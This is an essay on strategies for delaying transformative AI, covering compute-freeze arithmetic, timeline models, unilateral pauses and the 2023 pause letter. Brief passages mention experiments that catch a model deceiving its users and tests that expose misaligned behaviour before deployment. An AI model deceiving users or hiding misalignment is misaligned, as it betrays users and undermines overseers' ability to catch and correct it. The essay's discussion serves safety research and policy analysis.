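# Which interventions buy time before transformative AI: eight cases and how their delays are estimated

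## What it means to buy time, and which delays count

In debates about AI safety, buying time means acting so that transformative AI arrives later than it otherwise would. The delay gives researchers longer to study how to control advanced systems, companies longer to develop safeguards, and governments longer to decide what rules they want. Persuading an engineer to leave a laboratory that builds ever stronger models would count, and so would a treaty limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Inventing a better lie detector for AI models would not count, because its direct effect is to make the models safer, not to delay transformative AI.

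The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses it for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under Karnofsky's more concrete definition, any one of three things is enough. AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a change. They could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or over half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing humans. Or AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the change directly. The term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and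 superintelligence, which greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Karnofsky wanted it to cover both, as well as systems that lack many human abilities.

Transformative AI is meant to bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution, but readers tend to imagine something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blamed this on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history to show that they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than in response to the Black Death or the world wars. The threshold is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found it far from obvious what a "comparable" change would consist of. Historians could argue for years about when transformative AI arrived, so nobody will ever be able to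 measure a delay of a few weeks directly. In practice, people measure the timing of earlier events, such as the start of a training run or the release of a model, and infer the delay to transformative AI from that.

### The 2022 proposal

In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on the forum LessWrong. Until a few months earlier they had encouraged nearly every technically able person they met to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, but now they thought too many people were doing so. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to buy time, and recommended 40 to 60%. Among people who recruit and organise others in the field, they wanted the share to rise from about 10% to between 20 and 40%. They assumed that AGI was 5 to 15 years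 away and that existing approaches to alignment would probably fail, and anyone who rejects either assumption has much less reason to follow their advice.

Their second post, *Ways to buy time*, sorts the work into seven kinds. Three are forms of persuasion: talking to the researchers who build AI, writing up the dangers in terms an engineer would accept, and holding events where builders and safety researchers meet. Two more happen inside companies, by supporting their safety and governance teams and by promoting standards. Its examples of standards include rules against publishing methods that make AI more capable, and OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a rival that gets close to AGI first and to assist it instead. The remaining two, demonstrating failures in existing models and finding flaws in proposed safety methods, are borderline cases under the definition.

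An experiment that catches a model deceiving its users buys time if a company sees the result and postpones its next model. The experiment doesn't fix the problem itself, but it is also ordinary safety research, since other researchers learn from it what to fix. Larsen and colleagues expected most of the benefit of their whole list to come through delay, with one important exception. They thought tests and demonstrations might matter mainly because they stop a company from deploying something catastrophic. When counting such work as buying time, it is sensible to include only the delay it causes and not what researchers learn from it.

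Governments barely appear in the list. Larsen and his co-authors wrote that they had little experience with governance and even less with interventions involving the state. By July 2026, Larsen was proposing action on a much larger scale as one of six authors of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen wanted the development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

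### Twelve days

The 2022 post gave four reasons for buying time. First, a delay helps every safety researcher at once. Second, some delays fall just before AGI, when time may be most valuable. Third, many people are better suited to buying time than to alignment research. The authors thought the best alignment researchers might be worth more than 50 to 100 median ones, so a median researcher could do more by giving the best ones longer to work. Fourth, buying time has side benefits, such as trust between companies.

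The first reason carries most of the weight, and a reader who signed himself Emrik put it into a formula under the post. Suppose that an average researcher does *x* units of work a year and that *n* years remain before transformative AI. By staying in research she contributes *x × n*. If she spends those years on delaying AI by *m* years instead, all *p* researchers get *m* extra years, in which they do *x × m × p* units of work. The *x* cancels, so the delay is the better use of her time if

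*m × p > n*.

A common guess in 2022 was that there were about 300 alignment researchers, and the middle of the authors' range for AGI is ten years. One person working for those ten years would then break even by delaying AGI by 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days. With five years left, the break-even delay is six days, and if the field doubles, as it roughly did between 2022 and 2025, the delay halves again, to three days.

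Emrik called the comparison naive, and it is, because it treats every researcher as average and assumes that safety research and delaying AI have no effect on each other. The authors' own rough estimate was much lower than the number 300 suggests. They thought an hour a researcher spent on delaying AI would gain between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. Spread over 300 people and ignoring the adjustment, that is a delay of roughly two to six days for each year one person puts in. They were still revising the estimate and did not show how they reached it.

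Linch, another commenter, came to the opposite conclusion by comparing the 300 alignment researchers with the perhaps 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable. By this count, an average person trying to slow the 30,000 would be a hundred times less effective than one joining the 300, so only someone a hundred times better at delaying AI than at safety research should switch.

The reply was that the 30,000 affect both sides of the comparison, because they shorten the time available, which hurts the safety researcher as much as the person trying to slow things down. The total amount of safety work is the number of researchers times their rate of work times the years they have, so raising any of the three by a third of a percent has the same effect. One average researcher among 300 adds about a third of a percent to the work, and someone who extends the time by a third of a percent contributes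 as much. Added time also becomes more valuable as the field grows, whereas each new researcher probably adds a little less than the last, because earlier ones have taken the easier problems.

This seems right about where the threshold lies. It leaves open how hard the threshold is to reach, and there the 30,000 come back in. Suppose, crudely, that AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it. Persuading one of the 30,000 to quit for the whole ten years then delays AGI by about three hours. Getting to 12 days takes a hundred such resignations, which is Linch's factor of a hundred again. One participant thought the people who really move either field numbered more like 30 and 3,000, but that changes nothing, because the ratio is the same. On these figures, winning people over one at a time is a poor way to buy time unless one is very good at it or reaches people who matter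 far more than average. The strategy needs leverage: a rule that binds a whole company, a standard that several companies share, a law. (Real progress also depends on chips and money, so headcount alone cannot say how long a delay would be.)

The effort could also bring transformative AI sooner. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, warned in a comment on the post that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly draws more of them into building it.

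Researcher-years are only a stand-in for lower risk. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* weighs the reduction in risk against the harm of waiting. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, writes in a personal capacity. About 0.75% of people alive die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two losses one counts. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades. He also expects that even if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research, it will still matter how long they have to do it.

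### Late time

A month of delay is worth more at some times than at others. Larsen and colleagues especially valued "end time", their term for the last stretch before AGI. In their example, AI development runs at full speed until a company is about to deploy a model that would improve itself into transformative AI. A test then exposes misaligned behaviour, the company slows down and warns its rivals, and the months that follow count as end time.

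Some benefits of those months come with any delay: the whole field gets the extra time, the field is larger and better informed than it was, and researchers whose work has to proceed in sequence can take more steps. Two other benefits exist only near the end. Researchers then know which designs and training methods the builders will use for AGI, so they can tailor their solutions to them, and they can set powerful AI assistants to work on the problem. The authors thought it plausible that a year of alignment research with such assistants would be worth five to ten years of research as it was done in 2022. In Emrik's formula, that would reduce the break-even delay from 12 days to between one and two and a half days. Slowing the field earlier, by publishing less or by talking researchers into other careers, brings the general benefits but not the two that exist only near the end.

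One can use this reasoning to argue against slowing down at all in the near term. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the arguments people give for not trying: if safety work goes best just before the dangerous system exists, perhaps we should get close quickly and stop there. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a similar position. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move fast to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, and the waits it recommends are mostly under ten years. His reason differs from Larsen's. He considers only people alive today, some 170,000 of whom die every day, and a successful superintelligence might save most of those who live to see it. Carlsmith calls leaving out future generations "a morally glaring omission". Including them makes longer delays look better, even early ones.

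*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) more directly challenges the view that late time is more valuable. It presents a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In its benchmark scenario, a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, when AI begins to gain power quickly, reduces the cumulative hazard (the running total of catastrophic risk) by 0.117. The reduction shrinks the later the pause begins, and from month 15.9 onward a pause does harm. By then the current AI model is itself dangerous, so a pause prolongs exposure to it, and little of the risk that new knowledge could have prevented still lies ahead. If the developer moves research computing to safety work during the pause, the first month reduces the hazard by 0.255 and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

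In the same model, late time can be worth more than early time if stronger AI makes safety research productive enough, as Larsen and colleagues expected. The models that exist during the delay must also be unlikely to cause the disaster themselves, a condition that people who favor late time tend to forget. The factor of five to ten was a guess, and month 15.9 comes from one scenario, so I would not rely heavily on either number.

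### Five questions to ask of a delay

People use "delay" both for a model released two months late and for a decade without superintelligence. Five questions help determine how much a given delay was worth.

1. Did it delay training or research, or only a release? In a release delay the public waits for a finished model while the company may carry on training the next one. A training delay moves the next one. Larsen and colleagues passed rather quickly from the first to the second when they hoped that a worrying test result would make a company hold back a model and, ideally, lead several companies to slow down and add years to the timeline. Holding a model back can protect people from that model. It postpones transformative AI only if it also hampers the work on successors, for instance because the company needed the revenue, and it will hardly do so if staff go on using the withheld model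 for their own research.

2. Did it slow the whole field or one developer? A company that slows down alone can do so for as long as its lead lasts before it falls behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If the nearest rival is three months back, three months is the limit. In 2022 Larsen and his co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. They thought that slowing only the most cautious of the leaders would probably do harm, and Larsen considered the risk of handing AGI to someone more reckless the strongest argument against buying time. A delay that binds everybody avoids this problem, at the price of being much harder to arrange.

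3. Did it buy early or late time? Nobody may know until afterwards. As felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, points out, the window in which effort counts most has no sharp beginning, and one can be inside it without realising. Lingering there also gives thieves longer to steal a dangerous model. Early and late time can compete as well: a careful company that spends its lead now will have none to spend when the dangerous systems are close.

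4. Was the delay later recovered? A developer that starts a training run three months late may still finish on schedule, by using more chips or by borrowing methods that others worked out in the meantime. Only the net delay, what is left after such catching up, gives anyone more time before transformative AI.

5. Can the intervention take the credit? A company that postpones a model after a public campaign may have been short of chips, or unhappy with the model. Its own explanation is evidence, but weak evidence, because caution sounds better than a failed training run. Better evidence would be a decision that followed directly from a test result or a legal duty, or a comparable company that faced no such pressure and kept to its timetable.

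## How the length of a delay is estimated

Suppose that from today nobody may train an AI model with more computation than the largest training run so far has used, though companies can still hire researchers and improve their methods. Depending on how the delay is calculated, this cap would postpone transformative AI by two years or by more than a century. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about how fast AI methods would keep improving under the cap.

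### Growth arithmetic

The quickest calculation assumes that transformative AI arrives when effective compute reaches some threshold. Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so a method that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles it. The calculation requires two growth rates and a guess at the arrival date.

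Let computation grow by a factor of *c* each year and efficiency by a factor of *a*. Effective compute then grows by *c × a*, so the logarithms of the two rates add up. If the threshold is *T* years away, the distance still to cover is *T* × (log *c* + log *a*). A freeze reduces log *c* to zero, and developers have to cover the same distance at the speed of log *a* alone. Divide the distance by that speed, subtract the original *T* years, and what remains is

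*delay = T × log c / log a*.

If the threshold for transformative AI is five years away, with computation growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x, halting the growth in computation now delays transformative AI by about 7 years, to 12 years from now. If efficiency grows 6x a year and the threshold is still five years away, the delay is about 4.5 years.

The delay is proportional to *T*, so a later freeze gains less time. With one year to go, the same freeze at 5x and 3x delays the threshold by about 18 months. Slowing the growth of computation from 5x to 2.2x a year halves its logarithm, but delays a threshold five years away by only 2.1 years, less than half the delay from a full freeze.

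The figure for growth in computation is fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Across that interval, the seven-year delay varies only between 6.3 and 8.2 years.

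Efficiency is much harder to measure. Researchers hold performance fixed and ask how much less computation developers need each year to reach it. Some pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least computation, and draw a trend line through them. Others fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Both methods have little data to work with, because companies often keep their training computation secret and most tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter collects the estimates for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and their error bars range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. One of these estimates, by the same writer, assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given moment. He concedes this is false and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

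Several well-known figures are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, under which the computation needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months, or falls about 3x to 4x a year. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because one of them measures how fast the cost of running a model falls, while the freeze example depends on the cost of training one. That figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked how quickly the price of a given test score fell, using only openly available models and dividing out the falling price of hardware.

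At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates about 60x a year. It draws lines through the cheapest models at each level of performance and averages the slopes with subjective weights. But matching an existing model is easier than building the first one at that level, because a developer can train a smaller model on the existing model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. Under a freeze, developers would have no stronger model to copy, so 60x is probably too high for this purpose.

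The newsletter's best guess is 10x a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. For a threshold five years away and computation growing at 5x, the freeze then has these effects:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years until threshold after the freeze | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| 3x | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| 6x | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 10x | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 50x | 7.1 | 2.1 |

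Anyone who quotes a single number from this table has picked a row, and the evidence for picking one over its neighbours is weak.

### When better methods need computing power

All the rows share the assumption that efficiency keeps improving at the old rate after the runs stop growing. This may be wrong, because researchers measured that rate while computation was growing fast, and the growth may have caused part of the improvement.

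Some methods help only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from modern models one at a time to see how much each had contributed. At small scale, these innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

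Much of the missing factor appeared when the researchers varied the size of the training runs. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If that trend continued to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Freezing computing power at its 2012 level would have prevented most of that gain, even if researchers had invented the same methods on schedule. However, the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude that nobody tested, and the experiments left out improvements in training data, which may explain much of the measured progress.

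The other reason is that finding a better method takes experiments, and experiments use chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a model based on this. It measures progress by the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

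Their argument has four steps.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, *A × C*, where *C* is the computation used in training and *A* the efficiency of the methods.
2. Efficiency improves through experiments: *dA/dt* is proportional to *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>. Here *E* is the computation spent on experiments, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
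3. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. It can hold steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.
4. The time horizon and computation each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. For both to be true, every 1% of additional effective compute must have lengthened the horizon by the same percentage. If that continues, and if training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the horizon grows in proportion to computation.

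Halving the growth rate of computation therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A milestone five years away would then be ten years away, compared with about seven under growth arithmetic with efficiency at 3x. Whitfill and his co-authors get longer delays because a shortage of chips limits both the training runs and the research that makes them more efficient.

One estimate of the delay from slower growth in computation uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, in which computation grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under that projection, models that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth in computation has slowed.

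The evidence for the crucial fourth step is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training computation but hardly in method. On a logarithmic scale, straight lines with the same slope for both families fitted well, explaining about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how the Llama models divide computation between size and data. The trend flattens somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, each further gain takes more computation than the last, and the delays are longer. The same slowdown would then delay the ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

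The model also leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them as a second input, halving the growth of computation slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If, as this suggests, computation accounts for about 90% of the growth, stopping all growth in research staff while computation kept growing would slow progress by only about 10%. That strengthens the case against trying to slow AI by persuading ordinary researchers to leave the field one at a time.

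A full freeze also freezes experiments. Efficiency then starts out growing 3x a year, but its growth slows as ideas become harder to find. Even with a mild β of 0.3, the equation implies that covering the distance in the five-year example would take about 170 years. This is not a reliable forecast, because the equation leaves out AI systems that do research themselves. Whitfill and his co-authors say the equation stops applying if such systems can speed up progress without more chips.

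### Timeline models

Timeline models try to include those systems. The AI Futures Project describes one of the most detailed in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model starts from METR's time horizon and a guess at how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder. It then slows the trend where chips, investment or recruits become scarce, and speeds it up as AI takes over more of the work. The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the last stage, AI systems do all the research and improve themselves until they either reach superintelligence or run short of computing power.

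To estimate a delay, one runs the model twice, with and without the intervention, and compares the dates. The developers have done this for a freeze on the growth of computation for training and experiments, using the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. Without a freeze, the automated coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence about 16 months later. With a freeze from the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039, and superintelligence takes well over five more years. With a freeze from the start of 2029, the automated coder arrives only about a year late, in March 2031, and superintelligence follows about four years later.

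Growth arithmetic at 5x and 3x gives a delay to the automated coder of between four and five years for the early freeze and under two for the late one. In the timeline model, the first delay is twice as long and the second roughly half as long. Under the model's settings, computation supplies about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort, so a freeze eventually slows the improvement of methods a great deal. The effect is small at first because installed chips keep running and researchers lose only the chips that would have been added later. Averaged over about twelve years, methods improve at half the normal speed. Bigger training runs normally supply half of all progress, and the freeze stops that contribution too, so overall progress falls to roughly a quarter of its original pace. When a freeze begins only a year before the automated coder, the shortage has too little time to slow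 research much.

The late freeze is still worth more than that one year because it delays superintelligence by almost four years. Most of that delay comes after the automated coder arrives, in the late period that Larsen and his co-authors valued most. The length of the delay depends on the milestone, so an estimate that doesn't name one means very little.

Taking chips away causes a longer delay than stopping growth in their number. A modified version of the model compares two projects that start with the same AI systems and get no more chips, but one keeps only a tenth of its computation. That project takes about six times as long to get through the remaining stages, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Its rate of progress drops to a tenth at first, then partly recovers because the project keeps the models it has already trained and each improvement in method lets it do more with the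 remaining computation.

All these figures depend on guesses. According to the project's description, only some of the settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive. Thomas Kwa of METR criticises the model for its sensitivity to one of its 33 parameters, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he notes that this parameter alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Subtracting one run from another doesn't remove the problem, because the delay depends heavily on the time remaining, as the growth arithmetic showed. A freeze in 2027 has one year to work if the automated coder is due in 2028 and 22 years if it is due in 2049.

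Kwa instead built a model with eight parameters. In its median run, AI systems do 99% of AI research and development by 2032. The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much automation each gain in capability brings. The relative weight of labour (human and AI) and computation matters little, because both are growing fast.

Kwa's treatment of labour also shows why a shortage of researchers might matter less over time. Human researchers concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. If there are *L* researchers and AI does a fraction *f* of all tasks, the labour available for each remaining task is *L*/(1 − *f*). If a company loses a tenth of its researchers when AI does half the tasks, its labour per remaining task returns to its previous level once AI does 55% of them. On his assumptions, any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036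 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and warns against putting much weight on the exact dates.

### Asking forecasters

One can also estimate a delay without a model, by asking forecasters when transformative AI will arrive if, say, governments limit training runs in 2027, and when it will arrive if they don't. The difference between the two dates in this conditional forecast is the estimated delay. Forecasters can take into account factors that models leave out, such as chip smuggling or a government that loses interest after an election.

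Even estimates of a single date vary widely with the definition and wording of the question. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey gave a year and asked for a probability, or gave a probability and asked for a year. A six-month delay would be undetectable among differences of that size unless the same people estimated the date both with and without the intervention, using the same definition and wording.

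Even careful answers might not measure the intervention's effect. Governments are more likely to limit training runs if AI has frightened them, and AI is more likely to have frightened them if progress has been fast. Forecasters could therefore reasonably expect transformative AI sooner with a limit than without one, even if they believe the limit itself causes delay. A better question would have the limit come about by chance, for example through one vote in an evenly divided legislature, so that forecasters learn nothing about the state of AI from the fact that it passed.

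The ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the plan's goal, not a forecast of this kind, so it is poor evidence that governments would achieve that delay by carrying out the plan.

### When one developer stops

The freeze in these calculations applies to everyone. Most real cases involve one or a few companies, so their delays need two corrections before being compared with the figures above.

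Suppose the leading developer stops for *d* months, and a rival who works equally fast is *L* months behind. If *d* is smaller than *L*, the leader resumes while still ahead, and every later milestone comes *d* months late. If *d* is larger, the rival reaches the point where the leader stopped after *L* months and takes the lead. Later milestones then come *L* months late, however long the leader waits. The delay to the frontier is therefore at most the smaller of *d* and *L*. With a rival four months behind, a six-week pause can delay the frontier by six weeks, and a two-year pause can delay it by four months.

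This rule quantifies what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. If several companies stop together, *L* is the distance from the leader to the first company that carries on. For a national law, it is the distance to the best developer abroad. The rule also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader. A rival that wins over the leader's customers and engineers may speed up, making the delay shorter than *L*. A rival that has been copying the leader's models may slow down with nothing new to copy, and the delay could then exceed *L*.

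Researchers can estimate *L* by finding how long ago the leader performed at the follower's current level. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. That figure compares open-weight and closed models on one skill. The gap between the two leading companies may be much smaller and may vary by skill.

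The second correction is for catch-up. Imagine that a company postpones a training run by four months but goes on buying chips and improving its methods, so that its effective compute keeps growing at 5 × 3 = 15x a year. When the run finally starts, it can be about 2.5 times as large in effective compute as the one on the original schedule. Nobody had the intermediate model for four months, but if the company didn't need it for designing the next one, its later models may arrive almost on time. If *r* is the share of the delay that developers recover in such ways, then

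*net delay = (the smaller of d and L) × (1 − r)*.

A six-month stop, a rival four months behind and a recovery of one half leave two months. Outsiders can sometimes observe *d* and estimate *L*, but for *r* they would need to know what the company's researchers and chips were doing in the meantime. (After an international cap, chips stockpiled while it was in force could produce a much larger recovery, known as an overhang.)

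Short delays are easier to judge by how much capability they forgo. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, a net delay of *d* months makes it shorter at any given date by a factor of 2<sup>*d/D*</sup>. For a six-week delay and a four-month doubling time, the factor is about 1.27, so a company that would have had a model for ten-hour tasks has one for tasks of just under eight hours. At the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, the factor is only 1.15. For a one-year delay at the four-month doubling time, it is eight. A six-week delay therefore reduces capability more when progress is fast, but it gives safety researchers no more working days.

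### The world without the intervention

Every delay given so far is the difference between the date transformative AI would arrive with an intervention and the date it would arrive without one, and only one of those dates can be observed. The other is usually estimated by extending past growth in computation, but there are good reasons to think that this growth will slow even without an intervention.

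Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027. The largest companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that spending on computation grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x. Epoch AI expects these companies' growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they use most of the supply. Speeding up production takes time. Epoch AI estimates that building a cutting-edge chip factory from scratch takes four to five years.

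If training computation would have grown by only 2.5x a year even without the freeze, the threshold that looked five years away is really 6.7 years away. Developers still reach it after 12.3 years under the freeze, so the freeze delays it by 5.6 years instead of 7.3. The chip industry accounts for the other 1.7 years. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's own spending plans delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by four years, without any intervention.

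Better models reduce this uncertainty less than one might hope. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because it had improved its model and partly because of new evidence about AI, not because anyone had delayed anything. For a single company's pause, the missing information is the start date planned before anyone raised a safety concern.

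## Persuading the people who build AI: the 2023 pause letter and other outreach

The best-known attempt to delay AI by persuasion is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and work on existing systems could continue. The institute agreed with OpenAI's earlier remark that "at some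 point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The Decoder also found the names of the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The total has since reached 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose agreement mattered most, did not sign.

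None of those three companies announced a pause, and no known training run started later because of the letter. In May 2023, two months into the proposed six, Google said it was training a new model called Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI would probably have spent those six months the same way without the letter. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, and long gaps between OpenAI's largest runs were normal, since it had finished training GPT-4 the previous August and then tested it for months.

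Even if every company had complied, the pause would have delayed transformative AI by less than six months. The letter restricted only training runs above GPT-4's level, so companies could have kept buying chips and improving their methods. With effective compute growing 15x a year, as in the earlier example, the first runs after the pause could have used almost four times as much effective compute as the runs it postponed. If developers had recovered half the delay, three months would have remained, and that time would have come early, when transformative AI was still years away.

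Outreach that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth trying, because three extra months for 300 alignment researchers add up to 75 years of research. If organising the letter took one person a year, a 1-in-75 chance of full compliance would have gained as much research time, on average, as the organising took, provided the letter did no harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the autumn of 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Such a ban has no fixed period and could last decades, but only governments can impose one, and by October 2026 none had. The institute lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter. They may help a legislator who wants such a law, but so far they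 have not visibly slowed anyone's work.

### Why convinced people keep building

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people worried about AI should at least consider slowing it down. She thought they were dismissing the idea as hopeless while spending years on technical problems that looked just as hard. She didn't insist that any particular attempt was wise, but she tentatively guessed that some would be. Around the time her essay appeared, slowing AI became a much more common goal among people working on AI safety. It is unclear how much her essay contributed, because Larsen and his co-authors had made a similar case about six weeks earlier, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two.

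Grace thought it was easier to persuade people of AI's danger than is commonly assumed. Taxi drivers and other strangers had readily discussed it with her, and the median machine-learning researcher in a survey already put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders that the risk was "a massive deal" would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

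In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. This was close to a test of whether persuading AI leaders slows development, and their companies went on training larger models. Signing a statement is easy, so the three may have been less convinced than they appeared, but one of Grace's own models shows why even sincere belief might not have been enough to slow them.

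In the model, two players each decide whether to build advanced AI. A player who builds loses one unit. If either builds, a catastrophe follows with probability *p*, and everyone loses ten units. If there is no catastrophe, a lone builder takes ten units from the other player. Grace sets *p* at 50%, and each player then does best by making the same choice as the other. Varying *p* shows how likely the players would have to think a catastrophe is before they chose not to build.

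- If the rival abstains, building is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 and abstaining is worth 0. Building is better as long as *p* is below 45%.
- If the rival builds, building is worth −10*p* − 1 and abstaining is worth −10*p* − 10(1 − *p*). Building is better as long as *p* is below 90%.

If the chance of extinction is 5 to 10%, as the surveyed researchers estimate, both players build. Grace says the payoffs are invented, and extinction should surely count for more than ten times the cost of the research. Setting the loss from extinction at 100 units lowers the first threshold to about 8%. The second stays at 90%, because the model assumes the rival has already created the danger and a second builder adds nothing to it.

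A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may still build AI while a rival does, in which case convincing that leader alone achieves nothing. If both leaders are convinced, and each knows the other is, they have reason to stop together. Larsen and his co-authors gave a similar answer to the objection that companies feel they are in a race. They hoped that explaining how hard alignment is would worry several companies at once, and that meetings between the companies' staff would build enough trust for an agreement.

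### One researcher at a time

*Ways to buy time* lists direct outreach to the researchers who build AGI among its three most important proposals. It proposes individual conversations as well as reading lists, because a general text often doesn't address a particular researcher's doubts. It gives no figure for how often such a conversation changes what a researcher does.

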